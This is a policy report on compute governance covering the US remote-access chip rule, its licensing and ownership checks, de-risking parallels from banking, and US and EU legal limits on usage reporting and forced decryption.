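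A simple location check creates much less to steal, and the largest data centres are too big to hide anyway. The June text requires Commerce to study whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities and how much defeating them at scale would cost. When Commerce drafts its first rules on chip security mechanisms, it must also ask the public how companies should share information securely. It has no such duty when it uses its separate power to keep a register, and the text sets no limit on how long the government may keep the records.

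## Who loses access when computing depends on licences and identity checks?

A government can enforce AI rules without reading private messages and still shut out people who have done nothing wrong. The clearest current case is the American remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026. Suppliers and data centres can follow most of it using customer lists, ownership records and chip counts. But whether a customer may rent a large number of chips depends on where its company or ultimate parent has its headquarters, and hardly at all on what the customer plans to do with them.

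### Whom the remote-access rule covers

The rule covers companies from Macau and from 22 countries under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) names China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba among them. A chatbot company with its office, staff and users in Kuala Lumpur counts as Chinese if its parent is in Shanghai. BIS had already set out the same test for chip sales in guidance of 31 May 2026, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain.

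Compute that reaches a covered company through somebody else also counts. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this includes compute used by a customer from another country that trains models for a covered company or provides models to one. A wholly Malaysian chatbot company could therefore bring its data centre under the rule by selling its model to a retailer in Shanghai.

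The data centre must check where a customer is headquartered and whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls it. A minority investor in Shenzhen would not by itself make the chatbot company Chinese, but the data centre would have to look into the investment and decide how much risk to accept. If the data centre can't or won't supply this information, the rule presumes that the chip supplier knows of a violation, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

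Data centres that already served covered companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS will decide case by case and has not said which factors it will weigh, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year. That could mean the rule affects few companies, or that many will give up their Chinese customers rather than apply.

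### How many chips reach the threshold?

The rule's limit of 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) is easier to picture as a number of chips. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

- 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832 TPP per chip
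- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

It takes fewer of the newer chips to exceed the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s would do so. A January 2025 US rule, which the government never enforced, would have let a single customer buy more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 758 of them cost roughly $24 million. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would take about 38 days to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP and more than a year to complete one of 10^25. The chatbot company's 10,000 chips, if they were H100s, would be about 13 times the limit. The limit is low enough to affect companies that don't train models near the frontier, and ChinaTalk points out that it also covers large services that only answer users' requests.

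Small customers can also reach the limit together, because BIS adds up the access that covered companies receive. If ten start-ups with Chinese parents each rent 80 H100s in the same data centre, they use 800 in total, and the operator has to get a licence or turn one of them away.

One exception may bring back the need to look inside a workload. The rule exempts compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users. It doesn't exempt systems that generate new content. An operator can't tell from chip-hours which kind of system a customer is running, so it must either accept the customer's word or examine the software. ChinaTalk notes that verification is up to BIS, and that a loose reading could exempt much of China's computing.

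### Licences for five more countries

A separate part of the rule now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer's customers are. Such a requirement already applied to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on the chips, the parties and their parent companies.

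| Who wants the chips | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-owned company renting 10,000 H100s in Germany | A licence |
| A Chinese-owned company renting 100 H100s in Germany, where the data centre has no other covered customers | No licence, but ownership checks |
| A Singapore university buying one server with eight H100s | A licence, unless a narrow exception applies |
| An American cloud company buying 10,000 H100s for its own data centre in Singapore | Monthly reports, and a licence only if it will serve covered companies above the threshold |
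| A Chinese company renting 10,000 H100s in Virginia | Nothing, because the rule covers only data centres abroad |

The last row may change, since ChinaTalk expects the government to deal with data centres inside the United States. Under the current rule, Chinese companies can rent American chips most safely in the United States.

The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the rules as creating a two-tier market, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those three companies already dominated cloud computing outside China. A local rival offering the same chips at the same price can still lose a customer because it can't say when the chips will arrive.

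Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that new projects by companies with Chinese links could be delayed by months. The licensing would also affect telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want their own chips, but companies that rent from an American cloud provider would be affected much less. Most people in these countries will therefore still be able to use AI, but the countries may lose the chance to own the computers it runs on.

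Malaysia has the most to lose in the region from AI chip curbs, according to the Malaysian bank CIMB. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that, in the bank's worst case, the curbs would take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. That case assumes a six-month disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction. The loss would be modest for a country whose economy grew 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but it would fall mainly on one industry.

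### The government's reasons and its legal authority

BIS (2026) justified the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on chip shipments. It singled out the five countries because it saw a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there would end up with prohibited users. Singapore, for example, accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue but used only 1 per cent of the chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said that most of the chips go straight to other countries. This makes the chips harder to track, though it is not necessarily suspicious.

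Remote access was also too large for a government worried about Chinese AI to ignore. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, and about a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. In its model, each further 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule blocks would set China's frontier compute back by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk calls its estimates of China's compute illustrative, but even half as many rented chips would mean the earlier controls had a serious gap.

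The legal case is less secure. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, because the seller shipped nothing to the customer. BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the new rule. BIS can answer that the rule still controls physical chips and merely considers who will use them.

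BIS also contends that part of the ban has existed since 2023. On its reading, a supplier already needed a licence to send chips to a data centre if one covered company would use more than half of the computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". BIS wants companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. A data centre that relied on the older advice may now decide against serving any Chinese customer, however small.

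### The June order and the customers it did not name

A company may go far beyond what a rule requires. The June 2026 order to Anthropic applied only to foreign nationals, but a hospital in Ohio would also have lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and access did not return until 1 July.

Customers had little chance to object. The order went to Anthropic, and no individual user had received a decision to contest. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law on export controls, also exempts decisions under it from the usual procedure for challenging a government agency in court. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what the law allows, but a business that depends on the model may not be able to wait for a ruling.

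Anthropic's choice to switch off two models was understandable. Checking every user's nationality would have taken far longer, and each mistake could have violated the order.

### What happened when banks had to check their customers

For decades, banks have faced a similar choice between examining each risky customer carefully and dropping the whole group, a practice regulators call de-risking. They face this choice because the penalties for breaking money-laundering laws can be enormous. HSBC, for example, agreed to pay the American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012.

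In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of banks near the Mexican border. An estimated 80 per cent had limited accounts for customers they considered a high money-laundering risk, or had not offered them accounts at all, because such customers attracted closer attention from regulators. Many of these customers ran lawful businesses that handled a lot of cash or traded across the border.

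Charities had similar trouble. The Charity & Security Network, an American group that represents them, reported in 2017 that about two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad had difficulty with banks. Delayed transfers were much more common than closed accounts. About 42 per cent said they sometimes carried cash instead, which is harder for the authorities to trace than a bank transfer. The group campaigns on this issue, but its survey covered more than 300 organisations.

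Banks also withdrew from whole countries. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the number of active correspondent banks (those that handle payments for banks elsewhere) fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. They withdrew more from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit money. Regulators partly wanted this, and some banks were also cutting costs, so identity checks can't explain the whole decline. But honest importers in those countries lost banking services along with money launderers.

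### How far does the comparison carry?

Whether a compute provider keeps a customer depends largely on whether the profit from that customer exceeds the cost of checking them. If, for illustration, a chip rents for $2 an hour, the provider keeps 10 per cent as profit, and an ownership check costs $5,000, the customer must rent 25,000 chip-hours before the provider recovers the cost of the check.

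| Customer | Monthly profit | Time to earn back the check |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up renting 8 chips | About $1,150 | More than four months |
| The chatbot company renting 10,000 chips | About $1.44 million | Less than three hours |

A provider would willingly check the large company but might turn away the small one. The banking evidence therefore applies best to small customers with complicated ownership, and least to a KYC scheme like the one Egan and Heim proposed, which would check only a handful of very large projects. The American rule falls between the two, because a data centre operator has to know who owns its small customers to work out whether they exceed the limit together.

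Losing a bank account is also much worse for most people than losing access to 758 H100s. A household needs an account to receive wages and pay rent, while a developer who is refused a large cluster may still be able to use a smaller one, an open-weight model or somebody else's service.

Companies appear to be acting cautiously in the first weeks of the rule. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the chip research firm's work, puts the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. Nvidia reportedly told partners to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. These are early figures from one firm, and the law requires some of the halts until companies get a licence.

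Chip factories' response to their new duties under the rule is better evidence of de-risking. TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to several Chinese companies, including phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk expects the government to approve most of the phone chips eventually. If ChinaTalk is right, the manufacturers are withholding products that the government does not want to block permanently.

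### Countries, researchers and people without papers

Countries with little compute depend most on checks made abroad. In 2025, researchers at Oxford University found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries. Developers anywhere else have to rent from a foreign company, which decides whether their documents are good enough. If a poor country's company register exists only on paper, or doesn't record ultimate owners, an honest developer there could look like a shell company.

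The abandoned rule of January 2025 would have allowed unlimited chips for buyers in 18 allied countries and set a default allocation of 790 million TPP for most others, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That default is about 50,000 H100s per country, or five times the chatbot company's cluster. The new rule has no such quotas, so Kenya or Peru is better off than under the old one. But BIS can add countries to the list of five, and the government has threatened import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

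For academics, access depends largely on who owns the machine. A researcher in Bangkok who rents a few chips from an American cloud company will probably notice no difference. If the university wants its own server, its supplier may need a licence, and the wait can use up several months of a two-year grant. Unlike a large cloud company, a university department usually has no export lawyers to handle the application.

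Rules on who may use a model are a much greater danger to people without accepted documents than a rule that starts at 758 H100s, which is unlikely to affect them. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Many Americans would also struggle if a provider had to exclude foreigners. A survey published in 2024 by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, and its partners found that about 9 per cent of voting-age citizens, or 21 million people, had no proof of citizenship readily available. If Anthropic had responded to the June order by asking every user for a passport, many people whom the government never meant to exclude would have lost access.

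### Could better verification widen access?

Supporters argue that hardware checks would let governments replace broad bans with narrow conditions. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple compare the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers could not reliably tell how far a car had been driven. They argue that if a chip could prove where it was and how its owner was using it, countries could export chips widely without intrusive surveillance. They propose a three-year, roughly $30 million research programme to develop the sealed guarantee processor that such proofs would need.

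The argument is strongest where a ban exists because nobody can check the relevant fact. The United States requires licences for chips sent to Singapore because they may be sent on to China. A reliable location check would address that worry, and BIS could then let a Singapore university buy a server without a long review. But if the chatbot company had a parent in Shanghai, it would still need a licence even if it could prove where its chips were and every detail of its work.

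There have been a few attempts to grant access in exchange for information. In October 2024, BIS let data centres abroad apply for advance approval. Once approved, they could receive shipments without the supplier needing a separate licence each time. The review could require details of the data centre's customers and security, and the host country had to give assurances, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024). The November 2026 rule abolished this route (National Law Review, 2026).

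In January 2026, the United States also agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Among other conditions, the buyer has to show adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips. The change made possible exports that had been almost ruled out. But the laboratory confirms the chips' performance, not their later location or use, so the change had little to do with the kind of verification that Ammann and Dalrymple have in mind. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, but BIS returned the applications without action, according to ChinaTalk.

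The exemption in the five listed countries is the clearest case of companies filing a report instead of getting a licence, but only American companies can use it. Nvidia's location software has so far been an extra condition for some foreign cloud companies, and BIS has not offered them lighter licensing in return.

Singapore may be the first real test of whether verification brings faster licences for local companies and universities. Wong has offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips, and the two governments agreed on 17 November to work on "trusted access" for users in Singapore. If the checks do speed up licences, supporters of verification will have an example to cite. As of early December, the licence requirement still applies.

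## What do privacy and free-speech law allow a government to demand?

Usage reports and ownership checks work only if companies hand over information, and the law limits what a government can make them hand over. Suppose the young chatbot company rents its 10,000 chips from an American cloud provider. Officials in Washington could ask the provider to do any of the following:

- report how many chip-hours the company has used and who owns it
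- judge whether the company's model is dangerous
- decrypt the company's data, or build a way for officials to read it

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines demands like these under the US Constitution. Lu concludes that the government can probably require reports of usage and identity, that its power to make providers assess models is more doubtful, and that a general order to build decryption tools is probably unconstitutional. A June 2026 Supreme Court decision strengthened Lu's case for protecting customers' data, but the case against forced decryption also rests on a weaker argument about free speech.

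### When does a demand for records count as a search?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a judge can issue only with probable cause to expect evidence in a particular place. Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, courts have treated an official's action as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable.

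For a long time, customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in a company's records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no Fourth Amendment claim over his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily shown them to the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same for the numbers a telephone customer had dialled. Under this third-party doctrine, anyone who gives information to a company takes the risk that the company will pass it to the government.

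The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police obtained at least seven days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search, because the records tracked the suspect into homes and doctors' offices and because nobody can carry a working phone without creating them.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) widened the exception. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's location records of every phone within 150 metres. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, then the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of records was not a search and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's location service. Six of the nine justices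 disagreed, five of them joining the main opinion. They held that obtaining the records was a search however short the period, and that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

### Chip-hours and customer names

Lawyers disagree about how much of the third-party doctrine survives *Chatrie*. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* argues that the Court ended the doctrine for a wide range of digital services, including those that hold health logs and browsing records. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) concludes that *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law, though they cover less than they did. WilmerHale's reading fits the opinion better, because the majority distinguished location data from bank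 and telephone records and did not overrule the earlier cases.

Chip-hour records are unlikely to be protected on either reading. Lu compares them to the dialled numbers in *Smith*, because the provider records them for its own business. A bill for 7.2 million chip-hours reveals a company's plans, but not personal details such as someone's visits to a doctor, and most people don't need 10,000 chips to take part in modern life.

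The law on login records is less settled. Several appeals courts have held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in an IP address. But the addresses from months of logins could show roughly where an engineer was each working day, and after *Chatrie* a lawyer could reasonably argue that collecting them is a search.

The provider has its own Fourth Amendment rights. Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. In 2015, the Supreme Court struck down that requirement 5–4 because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before complying, according to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. The lower court had treated the registers as the hotels' private property, National Law Review reports. A cloud provider could make the same argument about its customer files.

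This protection is fairly modest. JD Supra explains that if a hotel refuses an inspection, the officer can issue an administrative subpoena on the spot, which the hotel can then challenge before a neutral decision-maker. The Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015) reports that businesses that pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare" get less protection. A government worried about AI might put large data centres in that group, but the Court said in the hotel case that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards.

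A rule that requires regular reports above a fixed threshold is easier to defend than inspection on demand. In 1974, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a duty on banks to report large cash transactions. Justice Samuel Alito warned in his *Carpenter* dissent that regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission might soon need probable cause to order companies to produce documents, but regulators still issue such orders without it.

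Free-speech law is unlikely to prevent usage reports either. The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. But under the test in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. Lu thinks a report of how much compute a customer used and on which dates would pass.

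### The statute that Commerce overlooked

The most immediate obstacle to usage reports is a statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving the government their customers' records without legal process, with narrow exceptions such as the customer's consent or an imminent danger to life. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, pointed out that the companies bound by the Act closely match the cloud companies covered by the 2024 draft reporting rule. The draft therefore appeared to order them to do what the Act prohibits. A regulation can't override a statute, and the emergency-powers law behind the draft is older and more general than the Act.

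Their objection deserves weight because both have experience with government investigations. Salgado was a federal prosecutor and then ran Google's responses to law enforcement, and Litt was the chief lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence. They said Commerce might have an answer, but they found none in the draft.

The legal process officials need depends on the type of record. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) explains that a subpoena is enough for a customer's name, address and means of payment, while logs of internet addresses may require a court order. Stored content generally requires a warrant. The government can therefore investigate the chatbot company, but it can't use a regulation to make every provider send such records automatically.

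The Act doesn't prevent a government from making providers collect and keep the information. It also doesn't stop a provider from giving customer records (as opposed to content) to another private company. This may help the remote-access rule of November 2026, under which data centres answer questions from their chip suppliers. Congress could also add an exception to the Act, which it can't do to the Fourth Amendment.

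### Judging whether a model is dangerous

A cloud provider can tell from its billing records how many chip-hours a customer used, but it usually knows very little about the customer's models. A group of industry associations told Commerce in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that providers don't readily have information about customers' training practices or cybersecurity. The draft rule's test for dangerous models was also very broad, because it counted spreading misinformation as a malicious use. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that almost any system that generates text or images could meet that test.

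If a law requires a provider to search customers' files, the provider may become a government agent. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict private companies, so a provider that searches those files for its own reasons can tell the police what it finds. But a company that searches on the government's behalf must follow the same limits as the government. The Supreme Court hasn't given a clear test for telling the two apart. Some appeals courts ask whether the government knew of the search and whether the company mainly meant to help the government. Others also ask whether the government compelled the search.

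Most of the cases involve child abuse images. American law requires online companies to report the images they find but not to look for them, so in 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google had not acted as a government agent when it scanned a user's files. Facebook won a similar case by stating that it had an independent business purpose for scanning. Cloud providers would find it harder to claim such a purpose for inspecting models. Lu found no public sign that the leading providers examine what their customers train, so a court would probably attribute any new inspections to the law that required them.

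The draft rule avoided this problem by requiring providers to report only what they already knew. Lu thinks it would not have made them government agents. But it would have given them a reason to know as little as possible, and a provider whose customers encrypted everything would have had almost nothing to report.

Suppose a classifier flags the chatbot company's job and officials want to open the training data without a warrant. They can repeat a search the private company has already done, but they can't go beyond it. Two federal appeals courts have held that police went too far when they opened files or emails that software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Two others allowed it, one of them because Google's matching of known images was so reliable. Inferring training from a chip's power draw is much less exact than matching a known image, so even the more permissive decisions offer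 little support for opening a customer's files because a classifier flagged the job.

A provider might write consent to searches into its terms of service, but courts disagree about whether that works. One federal court held that a man had consented to Microsoft's scan of his cloud folders by accepting its terms. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court decided that an internet company's right to access emails did not end its customers' expectation of privacy. According to Lu, none of the three largest cloud providers states in its terms that it will monitor customers' content for law enforcement. They could add such a clause, but if the government required every provider to do so, customers could fairly say they had no choice.

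The First Amendment may also protect a provider from having to give an opinion. Lu argues that a judgement about what a model could do is not "purely factual", so courts would examine the requirement more strictly. A 2024 decision by the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states supports this. The court kept part of a California law on hold because that part made online companies assess how their products might harm children. But American banks have had to report suspicious transactions for decades, and deciding what is suspicious also takes judgement. A rule that listed observable warning signs would be legally safer than one that required providers to judge whether a model was dangerous.

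### Reading a customer's data

*Chatrie* protects customers most when officials seek the data itself. The majority compared location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. It did not limit this protection to encrypted data.

Before that decision, encryption was central to the argument. Lu compares an encrypted file to a locked briefcase, whose owner has clearly tried to keep people out. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment doesn't give anyone a right to stop the government from working out what a text means. The dispute matters less now, because a customer can argue that files are private even if they aren't encrypted.

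A ruling about one person's phone does not automatically cover a company's training data. The majority relied partly on how indispensable phones are, and it did not address rented chips. Justice Neil Gorsuch's separate opinion may be more useful to a business. He would ask whether the data are the customer's property, and he noted that many states already treat computer data that way. The big cloud providers' terms leave customers in control of their content, so the chatbot company would have a good claim under either approach.

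A warrant can overcome this protection. If officials have probable cause to think the chatbot company is committing a crime, a judge can let them search its files. But the provider may not be able to read the files, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers hold their own encryption keys and run jobs inside trusted execution environments. In July 2025, Google similarly moved the kind of records at issue in *Chatrie* from its servers to users' devices. It says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in that case.

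### Does an order to write decryption tools compel speech?

When a provider can't read the data, the government may want to force it to build a tool that can. In 2016, the FBI demanded that Apple write software to bypass the security of an iPhone that a gunman had used in San Bernardino, California. Apple objected partly on free-speech grounds. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) notes that the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the dispute was heard, so the court never ruled on Apple's objections.

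Lu's argument that such an order would violate the First Amendment runs as follows:

1. Computer code can express ideas, so the First Amendment can protect it.
2. Cloud providers publicly promise privacy, and their encryption software expresses that commitment.
3. An order to write a way around the encryption forces them to express the opposite view.
4. The government can compel such a message only by a narrow measure that serves a compelling interest. A backdoor into every customer's data is far too broad, and criminals could evade it by encrypting their files themselves.

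The first step has some legal support, but less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The best-known decision, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), is not precedent because the court withdrew it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court did hold that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. Both cases involved academics who wanted to publish code for other people to read and had not been ordered to write a program.

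Courts also distinguish what code expresses from what it does. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at the program's function. Lu acknowledges this line of cases and cites the commentators Mark Bennett and Kyle Langvardt, who think functional code may fall outside the First Amendment altogether. Lu replies that a cloud provider's encryption is expressive as well as functional because it carries out the company's public promises.

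That reply is too broad, because a carmaker that advertises speed could use it to call a compulsory speed limiter forced speech. Customers would also never see a decryption tool inside a data centre, and the provider could truthfully tell them that the law required it. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2006, when it upheld a law that pressed universities to give military recruiters the same help they gave other employers. The law schools had to send some emails and post notices, but the Court regarded this speech as incidental to a rule about conduct.

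The most awkward precedent for a free-speech challenge is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which since 1994 has required telephone companies to build networks that police can tap with legal authority. No court has struck down that duty as compelled speech, so a court would probably treat an order to build decryption tools mainly as a rule about how a product works.

The provider's better defence may be that no statute authorises the order. The 1994 Act doesn't require a telephone company to decrypt messages when only the customer has the key. In a separate case in 2016, a federal judge in Brooklyn refused to make Apple unlock an iPhone because he found that the law the government relied on did not authorise such an order. Lu's fourth step is also persuasive outside free-speech law, because a backdoor into everyone's files is hard to reconcile with the requirement that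 a search be limited to a particular place and supported by probable cause.

### What protection do foreign customers have?

Many rules on compute target foreign customers, who have the weakest constitutional claims. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. It has not decided whether the amendment protects a foreigner's data on a server in Virginia. But in a 2016 surveillance case, a federal appeals court said that the target's location mattered, not where the government collected the data. In 2020, the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

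A subsidiary incorporated in the United States is in a much better position to assert rights under US law than its parent in Shanghai. An American cloud provider can also assert its own rights when officials ask about a foreign customer. A Malaysian data centre that serves Chinese customers has neither advantage, so it has to rely on Malaysian law or do without American chips.

The Stored Communications Act gives foreign customers more protection than the Constitution does. In 2011, a federal appeals court held that the Act protected an Indian citizen's emails on Microsoft's American servers. The main exception to this protection is surveillance under Section 702. Salgado and Litt's objection specifically concerned foreign customers' records.

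### Privacy rights in the European Union

Under European law, by contrast, customers keep their rights when they give information to a company. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and communications in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. A law can limit these rights if it is clear, necessary and proportionate, and leaves their essence intact.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has repeatedly applied this test to laws that make companies keep records of everyone's communications. These records show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

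| Year and case | What the Court decided |
|---|---|
| 2014, *Digital Rights Ireland* | Struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies keep everyone's records for six months to two years |
| 2016, *Tele2 Sverige* | Countries can't require general retention of these records to fight crime, even serious crime |
| 2020, *La Quadrature du Net* | Countries can require it for a limited time during a serious threat to national security, with independent review |
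| 2024, *La Quadrature du Net* | Countries can require general retention of internet addresses even for lesser offences, if strict separation from other data protects people's private lives |

A duty to report very large training runs would probably pass this test because it would cover a few companies and chip-hours reveal little about anyone's private life. Keeping every cloud customer's login history would be much harder to justify, though the 2024 decision gives governments more leeway than they had before.

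Ownership checks collect personal data, including directors' home addresses and dates of birth. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' ultimate owners to the general public, but authorities and banks could still use them. A European government could therefore require a cloud provider to find out who owns a chatbot company, but would have trouble justifying making that information public.

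US rules can also conflict with European ones. The 2024 draft would have required providers to keep foreign customers' details for two years after an account closed. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that EU data-protection law often requires companies to delete personal data they no longer use. Under EU law, a legal duty can justify keeping such data, but only if the EU or a member state imposes it. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* added that stored customer data would attract hackers and further government orders.

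The EU mostly relies on developers, rather than cloud providers, to judge AI models. The AI Act requires a model's developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that it will. The Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what customers store.

The confidentiality duty in Article 78 of the AI Act covers trade secrets and source code, and the Commission must delete information once it no longer needs it. These rules limit what officials can do with a company's secrets, but don't let the company withhold them.

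Forced decryption faces stronger legal obstacles in Europe than in the United States. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice said that giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to private life, so no public interest can justify it. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found it disproportionate for Russian law to require the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt users' messages, because weakening end-to-end encryption for some users would weaken it for all. That court is separate from the EU, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights must protect private life at least as well as the convention the court applies. Neither case concerned a company's training data, and a court might accept more intrusion there, especially if the order targeted a single customer.

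### State "right to compute" laws

In 2025, Montana became the first American state to pass a "right to compute" law, which covers the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes. Any state or local government restriction on that ownership or use must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire and Ohio, have proposed similar measures.

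Under this law, Montana would struggle to require an operating licence for every AI chip, because a chip that stops without a signature clearly restricts its owner. A court might decide that the law doesn't apply to a duty to report chip-hours, because the customer can go on computing as before. The law also counts preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes among the compelling interests that can justify restrictions, and it requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure.

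Montana's law doesn't bind the federal government, because federal law overrides state law. Export controls and any federal licensing scheme would still apply in Montana. The law also doesn't require a cloud company to accept a customer it considers too risky. Because it is an ordinary statute, the state legislature can include an exception in any new AI law.

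## What limits would keep these powers narrow?

Courts often rule on a government power only after officials have begun to use it. The designers of a chip register or an operating licence can limit that power earlier by leaving out abilities officials don't need and dividing control over the rest. Sastry and colleagues proposed five guardrails for rules on compute, each aimed at a different harm.

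### Five guardrails and the harms they address

Exempting small-scale computing protects ordinary people and small firms from surveillance and paperwork. In 2022, AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, so a rule that covers only those chips does not affect phones and laptops. But governments can set lower thresholds for some kinds of model. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on most models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold for models trained on biological data at 10^23, a thousand times lower. Falling training costs will also let exempt computers do more dangerous things, so Sastry and colleagues suggest using the largest computers to develop defences before that happens.

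Privacy-preserving methods are meant to prevent leaks of personal data and trade secrets. Ideally, the regulator would learn only whether the computation followed the rules. Nuclear scientists have worked on the same problem using an "information barrier," which measures the radiation from a closed container but shows only whether it matches a warhead, because the full reading could reveal the weapon's design.

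Sastry and colleagues would also reserve preventive controls for catastrophic risks and threats to national security. Most laws let people act and then punish those who cause harm. An operating licence stops lawful work along with harmful work, and that restriction is easier to justify when nobody could pay for the damage afterwards. By that test, a government shouldn't use chip licences to prevent copyright infringement.

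Reviewing the rules at least once a year is meant to catch any that have become too strict or too loose as chips get cheaper and training methods change.

The last limit is meant to stop officials from abusing their power and companies from turning the regulator against their rivals. The law would restrict what information a regulator can request and from whom. It would also let the public comment on new rules, allow appeals to a court, protect whistleblowers, and place an inspector general and a consumer advocate inside the regulator.

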